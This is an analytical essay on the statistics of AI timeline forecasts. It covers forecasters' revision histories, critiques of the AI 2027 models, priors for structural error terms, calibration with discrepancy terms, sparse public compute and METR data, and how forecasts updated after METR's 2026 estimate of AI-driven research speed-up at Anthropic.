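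Some predictions were too high and others too low. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI on real programming problems, reached 74.5% by the middle of 2025, short of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Treating each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, raised the February estimate from about 65% to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The scenario was also faster than any of its authors' median forecasts, so they should have expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

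### The record of revisions

Forecasters also leave a record when they change their minds. Lifland has published the following medians for TED-AI, with reasons:

| Date | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Starting point of this record |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The first timeline models gave early dates |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to those models, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
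| November 2025 | 2035 | Preliminary results from the AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding agents than expected |

Two revisions moved the forecast later and two moved it earlier, with a root-mean-square size of 1.7 years over only 16 months. Most of the movement came from changes to the forecasting models in 2025 and from evidence about AI in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, results for newly released AI systems, and faster estimates of how quickly the horizon was doubling. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028.

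Kokotajlo based one change on direct judgement, lowering the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one after being impressed by the AI system Claude Opus 4.6. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling. If one new system can change the estimated requirement threefold, the distribution for that requirement should already have been at least that wide.

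Frequent revisions in both directions show that a forecaster is responding to something, and their size gives a rough idea of how much a well-informed person could still learn. But revisions don't measure error, since a forecaster who ignored all new evidence would never revise a forecast and could still be wrong by decades.

### Why the record is hard to use

The five factors in the table of past forecasts give a crude estimate of the scale. The root mean square of their natural logarithms is 0.9, which means a typical error of a factor of 2.5 in the waiting time. This figure includes parameter errors as well as structural ones. If structural errors made up half of the variance, they alone would give a typical error of a factor of 1.9. The half is a guess loosely based on the AI Futures Project's three years out of five. Applied to a gap of 3 OOM, a factor of 1.9 gives a range of 1.6 to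 5.7 OOM, or roughly 2 OOM in either direction. That is probably too high for the base case, because the older forecasts looked much further ahead.

Five errors would give only an imprecise estimate of the scale even if they were independent and resolved, and these are neither. A review by Sarma and colleagues, drafted by language models and directed and checked by researchers at the policy institute RAND, describes compute-based forecasting as a young field with few independent models and modellers. Single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting AI timelines. The review also cites an analysis of 95 older AI predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

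Some of the models are also based on earlier ones. Davidson's model and *GATE* use Cotra's method of setting the requirement, and the AI Futures Project took many of its modelling choices from Davidson's model. Forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this can lead to correlated errors. If everyone in a small community underestimates the same bottleneck, five forecasts may all repeat the same mistake.

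Such correlation affects a tempting shortcut, which is to use the disagreement between models as an estimate of σ. Suppose that the models' errors all have variance σ², and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The expected variance between the models is then

variance between models = (1 − ρ) × σ²

An error that all the models share shifts their dates together, so the spread between the dates doesn't reflect it. As of the end of 2025, the central dates were about 2030 for the rerun of Davidson's model, late 2030 for the AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters, 2032 for Kwa's model and 2034 for *GATE*. A simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue to the size of the world economy gave the end of 2031. The standard deviation of these five dates is a year and a half, or about 1 OOM in the base case. If the errors in these dates had a correlation of 0.75, the true scale would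 be twice that, or three years. These figures are rough, because the milestones differ and nobody can measure the correlation.

Changing a single assumption in one model can shift its forecast by more than the published models differ from each other. The AI Futures Model originally assumed that time horizons grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less effective compute than the one before. When Kokotajlo replaced this with steady exponential growth and kept the other parameters, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. The disagreement between published models is therefore best treated as a lower bound on σ, and the modeller has to judge how much to add for the assumptions those models share.

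Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts now look too late, the AI Futures Project's model of April 2025 looked too early, and its successor looks too late. This record is a reason to allow for errors in both directions, but it does not show that the two directions are equally likely. The long-range forecasts, which erred towards late dates, were mostly wrong about growth and requirements. The clearest errors in equations, those in the April 2025 model, made the date too early. An analyst who counted every miss as structural would conclude that omissions usually make forecasts too late, but counting only changes to equations could lead to the opposite conclusion from a single case.

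### A dispute about modelling by judgement

Some critics think that this much reliance on judgement disqualifies the models. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*. titotal's main complaint was that the models had little conceptual justification or validation against data, and that their added complexity hid this. In one version, for example, the forecasters fitted a curve to benchmark scores to estimate when AI would match the best human score. The simulation replaced the fitted result with a range that each forecaster had chosen, informed by the fit but substantially different from it.

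The critique also showed how an equation can overpower the data. In one scenario, to which the authors gave about 40% of the probability, AI's time horizon took 4.5 months to double and each later doubling took 10% less time. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. A reader who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds found that the simulation's most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model included no uncertainty in the 10%. Titotal then drew six curves, each of which could be said to fit the historical data, given some argument for ignoring the points that didn't fit. Their predictions for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never.

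Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed about the six curves and corrected several mistakes. Fixing a bug titotal found delayed the median by nine months. Together, the corrections, including some from a second critic, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. They did not accept the broader conclusion. They argued that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that intuition combined with an imperfect model is better than the alternative, intuition alone. They also defended the accelerating curve and later gave it more weight, on the grounds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

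Both sides recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland replied that this advice is hard to apply until someone specifies the uncertainty. Spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years would justify very different actions from giving some weight to AI company executives who expect rapid progress. Choosing σ is one way to specify the uncertainty. σ is also a judgement, so it does not answer titotal's complaint about missing evidence, but it does show readers how much the forecaster distrusts the equations. The corrections also provide a rare direct measurement of model error. Within months of one model's publication, outsiders found more than two years of error in it, equivalent to about 1.5 OOM in the base case. A forecaster who had set σ at 0.2 OOM for that model would have been far too confident.

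### Asking forecasters for the scale

Many people can say how long a delay would surprise them, but few have an opinion about the standard deviation of an error in effective compute. A modeller can therefore ask about years and convert the answer to effective compute. The modeller might ask, "Suppose all the model's inputs are right. What length of delay, caused only by things the equations leave out, would you expect to be exceeded just one time in 40?"

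Suppose a forecaster answers three years. In the base case, an error of 2 OOM moves arrival from 2.7 to 5.8 years, a delay of 3.1 years, so the answer corresponds to about 2 OOM. The conversion depends on the growth schedule. If growth stayed at 1.1 OOM a year, a three-year delay would correspond to 3.3 OOM.

The next step is to turn 2 OOM into a prior on σ. Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, proposed a method that needs only two numbers from the user, an upper value U and a small probability α that σ exceeds it. Their starting point is a base model, the simplest version of the model, in which the added component is absent. For a timeline model, this is the published equations with σ at zero. They measure how far a more flexible model departs from the base model, using the information lost when the base model stands in for it, and make the prior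 density fall at a constant rate as this distance grows. For a normal error the distance is proportional to σ, so the result is an exponential distribution:

probability that σ exceeds U = e^(−λU) = α

λ = −ln(α) ÷ U

With U at 2 OOM and α at 5%, the rate λ is 3.0 ÷ 2 = 1.5, and the median of σ is ln(2) ÷ 1.5 = 0.46 OOM. Measuring in doublings instead of OOM would change λ and the median of σ but not the forecast, because U would also be converted to doublings.

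The forecaster's answer was about the error itself, whereas U and α describe its scale. The two are not generally interchangeable, but they happen to agree for these numbers. Averaged over all values of σ, the error has a 5% chance of exceeding 2 OOM in one direction or the other, and so a 2.5% chance, or one in 40, of causing a delay that long. For other answers, the modeller has to find λ numerically. The second row below is for a forecaster who gives a three-year delay a 10% chance. Both rows include the base case's parameter uncertainty of 0.8 OOM and the runs with arrivals in the past.

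| Chance that omissions add more than three years | Rate λ | Median σ (OOM) | Chance of a wait of more than five years | Chance of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5 | 0.46 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1.1 | 17% | 3% |

Past forecasts fit the second row better. An outside review found 1.5 OOM of error in one model, and changes to equations and code moved the same group's dates by the equivalent of 1.9 OOM. A forecaster who picks the first row should be able to explain why the current model is much better than its predecessors. One possible reason is more testing, which Lifland gave as his reason for a smaller allowance in December 2025.

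An exponential prior has its highest density at σ = 0. Simpson and colleagues want this because, with no density at zero, the user gets the more flexible model even when the base model is true. In their experiments, exponential tails performed about as well as the heavier half-Cauchy tails, while normal tails did badly when the true model was moderately flexible. But their argument is about overfitting, where a flexible model mistakes noise for a pattern, and a timeline model has no arrival data to overfit. With the rate at 1.5, σ has a 14% chance of being below 0.1 OOM, so the equations are almost exactly right in one run out of seven. Anyone who finds that implausible can choose a prior that peaks above zero. Simpson and colleagues allow users to change their principles, and claim only that the resulting priors are useful, understandable, conservative and better than doing nothing.

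Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, praised the novelty of the approach but doubted that it would extend beyond specific models. They objected that notions such as "base model" are conceptual rather than mathematical, and feared that the method might only extend first-guess priors to larger families. The objection applies with some force to timelines, because either Kwa's model or *GATE* could serve as the base model, and each calls for a different σ. The exponential shape does not improve a poor guess at U, but it makes the guess a single, visible number in units that a forecaster can argue about.

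The wording of the question also affects forecasters' answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Even when the definition stays the same, changing the framing can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. A careful modeller would therefore ask each forecaster both how long a delay has a given probability and how probable a given delay is, and follow up if the answers conflict.

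The modeller should ask about speed-ups separately from delays, because equal errors in OOM do not produce equal changes in years. In the base case, an error of −2 OOM brings the milestone forward by only 1.8 years. If a forecaster's answers about delays and speed-ups still imply different scales after conversion to OOM, a symmetric error does not represent their view, and the modeller should give the error a non-zero average.

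When several forecasters answer, the modeller can let each simulated run draw one forecaster's prior at random, which preserves the disagreement that averaging their values of λ would hide. With equal weight on the two rows of the table, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 13%, and most of the very late arrivals come from the forecaster who trusted the equations less.

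## What data can and cannot teach about the term

Forecasters first set the scale of the error term by judgement, and data can then change it. Researchers have estimated the training compute of many AI systems and tested what those systems can do. These measurements provide evidence about how capability depends on effective compute. A modeller can fit a line and an error term to them, and the fit will predict new systems well if they resemble the old ones. It is much less reliable for the systems that matter for a timeline, which are several orders of magnitude further along in effective compute.

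### A calibration model for capability

For existing systems, a simple calibration model is

y = a + k × x + δ(x) + ε

Here x is a system's effective compute in OOM, and y is its time horizon, counted in doublings from some starting length. The intercept a and the slope k define a straight line, so k is the number of doublings per OOM. The discrepancy δ(x) is how far systems with effective compute x lie above or below that line because of factors the line omits. Dividing δ(x) by k converts it into OOM. The noise ε, with standard deviation v, is the error in measuring one system's horizon.

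Sung and Tuo describe how to fit such a model when its equations are quick to run, as a straight line is. Applied here, the procedure has five steps:

1. The modeller chooses priors for a, k and v, and for two numbers that describe the discrepancy. These are its scale σ and its correlation length ℓ, the distance in OOM over which errors stay similar.
2. For one trial set of values, the modeller subtracts the line from every measured horizon. The remainders, called residuals, consist of discrepancy and noise.
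3. The modeller calculates how probable these residuals are under the trial values. Systems with similar effective compute should have similar discrepancies, while their noise is independent.
4. Multiplying that likelihood by the prior gives the relative posterior probability of the trial values. A computer repeats the calculation for thousands of trial sets and keeps each about as often as its posterior probability warrants.
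5. To predict a new system, the modeller takes the height of the line at that system's effective compute and adds a discrepancy estimated from the residuals of nearby systems. Averaging over the sets from step 4 gives the forecast.

The procedure treats x as known, which is optimistic. People can estimate training compute, but they usually infer algorithmic efficiency from performance. If a modeller sets each new system's efficiency to the value that puts it on the line, every residual is zero by construction, and the fit provides no evidence about the discrepancy. The efficiency estimates must come from other data, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a different benchmark.

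### Gaussian processes far from the data

Step 3 needs a rule for how similar two systems' errors should be. With a Gaussian process prior, a common rule is

correlation between two errors = exp(−(h ÷ ℓ)²)

where h is the distance between the systems in OOM. If ℓ is 1 OOM, systems half an OOM apart have errors with a correlation of 0.78. At a distance of 1 OOM the correlation is 0.37, and at 2 OOM it is 0.02.

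Suppose, as an illustration, that a modeller already knows the line and has a single residual. The newest system performs as well as the line predicts for 0.5 OOM more effective compute. With σ at 0.5 OOM, noise of 0.2 OOM and ℓ at 1 OOM, the forecast discrepancy for later systems is:

| Distance beyond the newest system (OOM) | Expected discrepancy (OOM) | Standard deviation (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
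| 0 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The first estimate is below 0.5 because part of the surplus is probably noise. By 2 OOM, the forecast has returned to the prior, which is the line plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. More systems would not change this. In Sung and Tuo's general formulas, each residual's influence depends on its correlation with the new point, so distant residuals have little effect. In the base case the milestone is 3 OOM away, so the standard deviation of the error there is still the σ the modeller put in.

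With a longer correlation length, the data would inform predictions further beyond the observed range. If ℓ is 6 OOM, the correlation at a distance of 3 OOM is 0.78. But if the existing systems span only a few OOM, they provide little information about whether ℓ is 6 or 12, because an error that varies so slowly is almost a straight line over a short range. A modeller who chose such a long ℓ would mostly be assuming that the surplus lasts.

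The term predicts that capability will return to the line, which is sometimes implausible. In the table, the surplus shrinks from 0.43 to 0.01 OOM over the next 2 OOM, so capability advances only as far as the line predicts for 1.6 OOM. That is reasonable if developers had tuned the newest system to the kinds of task in the test and the advantage disappears on longer tasks, but not if they had found a better algorithm, since they would keep using it. A random walk, or a Gaussian process on the growth rate instead of the level, is a better choice for a modeller who expects gains to last.

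### Why more data do not separate growth from discrepancy

A discrepancy that varies slowly enough cannot be distinguished from a straight line. If δ(x) = d × x, the calibration model becomes y = a + (k + d) × x + ε, and data on x and y can identify only the sum k + d, however much we collect. Statisticians call this confounding. It also affects estimates of growth over time, where its effect on a forecast date is easier to see.

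Suppose capability has been rising as if effective compute were growing by 1.7 OOM a year. Part of this is a lasting rate, b, and part is a discrepancy, d, such as a burst of progress from a new training method. Before seeing the data, the forecaster expected b to be 1.1 with a standard deviation s of 0.3, and expected d to be zero with a standard deviation τ. (This s is unrelated to the volatility of a random walk. The letter τ stands for the prior scale of an error in OOM a year, to keep it apart from σ, which is in OOM.)

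The data fix b + d at 1.7, which is 0.6 more than expected, and the forecaster has to divide the 0.6 between b and d. With normal priors, the most probable division makes the two deviations jointly as small as possible, after dividing each by its own prior standard deviation. If q is the part that goes to d, the forecaster minimises

(q ÷ τ)² + ((0.6 − q) ÷ s)²

The minimum is where q ÷ τ² = (0.6 − q) ÷ s², which gives

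q = 0.6 × τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

The share of the surprise attributed to the discrepancy is therefore τ² ÷ (τ² + s²), and both τ and s come from the priors. The last column of the next table assumes the discrepancy fades immediately, so only b closes the 3 OOM gap.

| τ (OOM a year) | Share of the surprise assigned to d | Estimate of b (OOM a year) | Remaining standard deviation of b | Years to close 3 OOM |
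|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.64 | 0.09 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.40 | 0.21 | 2.14 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.22 | 0.27 | 2.46 |

If the discrepancy lasted instead, the milestone would arrive after 1.76 years for any τ. Forecasters who agree completely about the past can therefore differ by more than seven months about a date only two years away. The forecaster with the largest τ has learned very little about b, since their standard deviation for it has fallen only from 0.3 to 0.27.

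These figures assume a perfect record. To see the effect of an imperfect one, suppose each measurement of the growth rate has an independent error of 0.5 OOM a year, and s and τ are both 0.3.

| Number of measurements | Standard deviation of b + d | Standard deviation of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.21 |

The forecaster learns almost everything that measurements can reveal about b from the first ten. Further measurements make the sum more precise but don't change how the forecaster divides it. In *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, Plumlee (2017) wrote that the prior on the discrepancy becomes "a permanent fixture in the parameter's posterior", a general result that other statisticians had proved.

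The record is not much more informative about τ. If the forecaster starts with equal probabilities for the three values of τ, an observed rate of 1.7 would change them to 22%, 36% and 42%. That rate differs from the forecaster's expectation by twice the prior standard deviation of b, yet it favours the largest τ over the smallest by less than two to one.

Kokotajlo faced this problem in December 2025, when considering whether the speed-up in AI progress since 2024 would last. A forecaster who trusts the equations puts most of the speed-up into b and expects an early milestone, while one who suspects a temporary cause puts it into d. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives reasons the time-horizon trend could bend in either direction. It also acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The choice between b and d is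 close to such a guess, because the same measurements fit both.

Later data would eventually distinguish the two, since growth would fall to b once a temporary excess ended. But at 1.7 OOM a year, the 3 OOM gap closes in 21 months. If the excess lasted two years, the milestone would arrive before the excess ended.

Evidence about b alone, or d alone, is more useful than another year of the same measurements. Firm orders for chips, for instance, are evidence about how long compute can keep growing. If such evidence left the expected value of b at 1.1 but reduced s to 0.1, then with τ at 0.3 the forecaster would attribute 90% of the surprise to the discrepancy and treat that share as temporary. The estimate of b would fall from 1.40 to 1.16, and the arrival time would rise from 2.14 to 2.59 years.

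### An experiment with a known answer

Nobody knows the true values of b and d for AI, so it helps to look at a case where the truth is known. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, invented a simple machine that turns effort into work. Their model of it is a straight line, work = β × effort, and the true value of β is 0.65. The machine also loses some work to friction, which the model omits, so it actually produces

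work = 0.65 × effort ÷ (1 + 0.05 × effort)

At low effort, the model is nearly right. At an effort of 4, the true line gives 2.6 units of work and the machine produces 2.2.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015), a lecture on the experiment, gives the estimates of β from fitting the line with no discrepancy term. Each column covers a different range of effort, and the figure after ± is the stated uncertainty.

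| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

One small sample came close to 0.65 by luck. Otherwise, more data reduced the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. With 91 observations at efforts from 2 to 6, the estimate is 17 of its own standard deviations below the true value. The estimate also depends on the range of the data, because the best straight line through a curve has a different slope in different places. For the same reason, lines fitted to AI progress before and since 2024 may have different slopes without either being the "true" one.

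The researchers then added a discrepancy with a Gaussian process prior centred on zero, which assumes nothing about friction. The uncertainty about β became much wider and no longer shrank towards a wrong value as data accumulated, but the estimate was still wrong. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) reports average estimates of 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61. Both are further from the true value of 0.65 than the estimates from the line alone over a similar range.

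Within the range of the data, at an effort of 1.5, predictions were accurate and improved with more observations. The data stopped at an effort of 4. At an effort of 6, more observations did not help, and predictions were worse at even higher efforts. The discrepancy had returned to its prior, leaving only the fitted line to predict from. O'Hagan warned that prediction intervals in such cases are wide and "may still not be wide enough".

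Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan needed information about friction to get better results. They specified that the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort, and that the discrepancy is falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. With this prior, the average estimates were 0.641 and 0.638. They concluded that the confounding "will only be resolved with meaningful priors".

Knowing the true value of β would not have been enough to predict accurately. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0 units of work. A line with the best-fitting slope of 0.565 predicts 3.4, while one with the true slope of 0.65 predicts 3.9. The best-fitting slope predicts better because it includes some of the friction. A modeller who knows the true parameter therefore also needs to know how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data. Similarly, a perfect measurement of how hard software research is today could make a timeline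 forecast worse if the model still left out whatever will slow research later.

O'Hagan's second example is closer to a timeline because it involves the date of a future event. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Its temperature actually peaks at time 2.24, but the model assumes the wrong cooling curve. These are the estimates of the peak from 91 observations with no discrepancy term:

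| Period observed | Estimated time of the peak | Estimated peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 ± 0.47 | 19.4 ± 1.6 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 ± 0.13 | 14.8 ± 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 ± 0.04 | 11.9 ± 0.1 |
| Truth | 2.24 | 12.2 |

With observations up to time 1, the forecast peak is more than twice as late as the real one, an error of about six standard deviations. Observing until just before the peak halves the error in the date but cuts the stated uncertainty by nearly three quarters, so the forecast becomes both more accurate and more overconfident. Even with data that include the peak, the estimate is seven standard deviations too late. AI timeline forecasts could be too early or too late, but the example shows that a narrowing range of dates is weak evidence that a model is right.

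### What the remedies assume

Some uses of calibration do not require accurate parameter estimates. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) proved that predictions can be consistent, meaning that their error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, even though the parameter estimates can be unreasonable. This is possible because, for any parameter values, some discrepancy makes the total correct, so the error in the line and the error in the discrepancy cancel.

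The proof applies to predictions within the range the observations cover. A modeller could rely on it to estimate the time horizon of an untested AI system whose effective compute lies between those of two tested systems. It does not give the same assurance for an Automated Coder, which lies outside that range. The line continues there, but the discrepancy that cancelled its error within the range has faded.

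**Orthogonal discrepancies.** Plumlee removed the confounding by restricting the discrepancy. The method seeks the best-fitting parameter values, for example those with the smallest average squared error, and excludes from the discrepancy anything that a small change in the parameters could imitate. This makes the discrepancy orthogonal to the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each parameter. For the straight line a + k × x, the discrepancy must average zero over the range of the data and have no upward or downward trend, so it describes only the bends around the line.

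This makes the parameters identifiable, but the best-fitting values may not be the true ones. In Plumlee's version of the falling ball, a gravity of 6 metres per second squared with a slightly higher starting speed fits better than the true values, where gravity is 10. Plumlee accepted this and treated the parameters as depending on the real system, the model and the chosen measure of fit.

In the example with b and d, a change in b could imitate a constant discrepancy, so the method excludes it. The estimate of b becomes 1.7 and the arrival time 1.76 years. This estimate of b is a sound measure of how fast capability has been growing, but it doesn't show whether the growth will last, because the modeller has ruled out the temporary excess by definition.

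To recover a parameter's true value, the modeller needs some fact about the discrepancy that the data cannot provide. Li and Xiong divide the total error into a part due to wrong parameter values and an intrinsic part that remains at the true values, and they fix the average of the intrinsic part over some range. They prove that the modeller has to fix this average in advance, because otherwise a change in the parameter and a change in the average can offset each other exactly.

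Their estimates for two examples show how much depends on the constraint:

| Constraint | Simple machine (true value 0.65) | Falling ball (true gravity 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None; closest fit to reality | 0.566 | 7.41 |
| Intrinsic error averages zero over the whole range | 0.574 | 7.76 |
| Intrinsic error averages zero over the early part | 0.628 | 8.94 |
| The correct average, taken from the known truth | 0.650 | 10 |

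Assuming by default that the term averages zero hardly improves on the closest fit. Applying this assumption only to low efforts, or to the first half-second of the fall, recovers most of the difference, because friction and air resistance have had less effect there. The modeller needs to know only where the omitted effect is small, not its size. Li and Xiong considered this knowledge easier to obtain than the conditions on slopes that the simple machine's inventors used.

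A timeline modeller could apply the same idea by assuming that the temporary excess was zero before 2024. They would then estimate b from growth up to that point and count any extra growth afterwards as d. If the earlier rate was 1.1 OOM a year and the excess then faded, the milestone would be 2.73 years away, as in the original base case. But this estimate of b depends entirely on the assumption. A forecaster who thinks growth before 2024 was unusually slow, because researchers had not yet found the methods that now work, could use the same data to defend a much higher b.

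Most calibration methods do badly outside the range of their data. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) adds a term for errors that curve as the parameter moves away from its true value. In one test, with a true parameter of 2.5 and 61 observations for each method, the typical error was about 0.54 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, 0.80 for the closest fit and 0.01 for the new method. The new method's predictions also stayed closer to the truth for inputs beyond the observed range. The paper also reports good predictions for a real problem, the behaviour of multilayer mirrors at temperatures well above those in the training data.

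The tests favoured the method in two ways. The intrinsic error in that example did average zero over the observed range, as the method assumed. The simulator's formula also contained the expression (θ − 5/2)², where θ is the parameter, so the true value was a special point of the model, which may have made it easier to find. In another test, the estimate stayed close to the truth when the researchers deliberately used wrong averages, but that simulator's formula was also symmetrical around the true value. Timeline models have no such feature to help locate the true value. The mirror problem is more persuasive, but it concerns a physical process that engineers can rerun at a higher temperature to check the prediction.

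A group of systems that share a discrepancy but differ in their parameters can also provide information about the term. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) simulates such a group, with true parameter values ranging from 0.8 to 1.7. Ignoring the discrepancy gave biased and overconfident estimates. Sharing information about the discrepancy across systems gave intervals that covered the true values and were much narrower than those from fitting each system separately.

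AI companies look like such a group. Suppose the forecaster knows that the industry's lasting growth rate averages 1.1 OOM a year. Five companies' lasting rates vary independently around that average, with s at 0.3, and the companies all share one discrepancy, with τ at 0.3. The independent variations partly cancel in the average, so the forecaster would assign 83% of the average surprise to the shared discrepancy, compared with 50% for a single company. In practice, the industry's average lasting rate is the main uncertainty, since the companies use similar methods and buy similar chips. Adding companies cannot separate an unknown shared rate from an unknown shared discrepancy.

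### How little the public record contains

All these methods need systems for which both x and y are available. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked public records up to 12 August 2026 for a sample of 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

Compute estimates and METR horizons mostly cover different systems. All 35 open-weight systems in the sample, which anyone can download, had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but only 8 had a compute estimate, and none of those 8 was released in 2026. Costa points out that these gaps are unlikely to be random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the type of access and the date. A modeller who drops the incomplete cases therefore fits the line to an unrepresentative set of older systems.

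The calibration model has five unknown parameters (a, k, v, σ and ℓ) and only seven data points to estimate them from. The seven systems also cluster in time. A straight line through them cannot show whether the improvement came from compute, algorithms, data or longer computation when answering. The sample leaves out some AI systems, and companies know their own training compute, so a forecaster inside one could do better. Outsiders' estimates of σ and ℓ will mostly reflect their priors.

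The capability data also depend heavily on one source. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. If its tasks favour AI for some reason, all 52 results share the error, and averaging them does not remove it. No other long-running programme overlaps with METR's enough to reveal its particular biases. Costa does not blame METR, whose published accounts of its own limitations made the audit possible.

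Changes to the test can look like changes in AI. METR revised its time-horizon measurements in 2026, and seven systems had results under both versions. From these results, Costa estimated that each doubling under the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings under the new one, with a 95% range from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who had converted horizons into effective compute using the old version, and then measured recent progress with the new one, would mistake growth of 1.4 OOM a year for 1.7. This difference would be half the surprise in the example with b and d, with no change in the AI systems.

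The estimate of 1.2 is uncertain because it rests on only seven systems. According to Costa, reliably detecting a 10% difference between the two versions would take about 31 systems tested on both, if they were as noisy and as widely spread as those seven. Costa recommends that each time testers revise a benchmark, they deliberately choose systems to test on both versions, from different developers and across the whole range of scores.

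Controlled experiments could also help. Costa mentions Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved many intermediate versions and trained every model on data in the same order. Researchers can therefore study how capability changes during training while the data stay fixed. A similar project that measured time horizons would provide better estimates of k and of the discrepancy around the line. But researchers can afford to train a family of models only at scales well below the largest current systems, so the results would be even further from the milestone than the data forecasters already have.

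## Updating when reality surprises the model

Much of the data that could calibrate a timeline model is inside AI companies. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff examine some of its internal records. Their estimate of how much faster the company was improving its AI systems was in the far tail of forecasts less than three months old. Five days after METR published the estimate, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. How much a forecaster should update after such a result depends on how much of the error they attribute to the model's inputs, to its equations and to the measurement.

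### METR's estimate

METR's team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

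The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' systems, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

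The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

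Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. If the causes of a doubling multiply together and AI accounts for 80% of the effect on a logarithmic scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8 = 1.74, close to their figure. The probability of this speed-up was below 4% in even the most aggressive August simulations, Kokotajlo's. The speed-up also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had judged overall progress to be slower than in the scenario.

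All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers, to arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest influence on these forecasts.

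### Filtering the simulations

One of their methods left the AI Futures Model and its parameter distributions unchanged. They kept only the simulated runs in which AI's effect on the pace of progress matched the estimate. Those runs gave a new median date for SAR of February 2027.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling:

1. The computer draws a set of parameter values from their priors.
2. It runs the model and records the speed-up in November 2026.
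3. It keeps the run if the speed-up matches the observation, and otherwise discards it.
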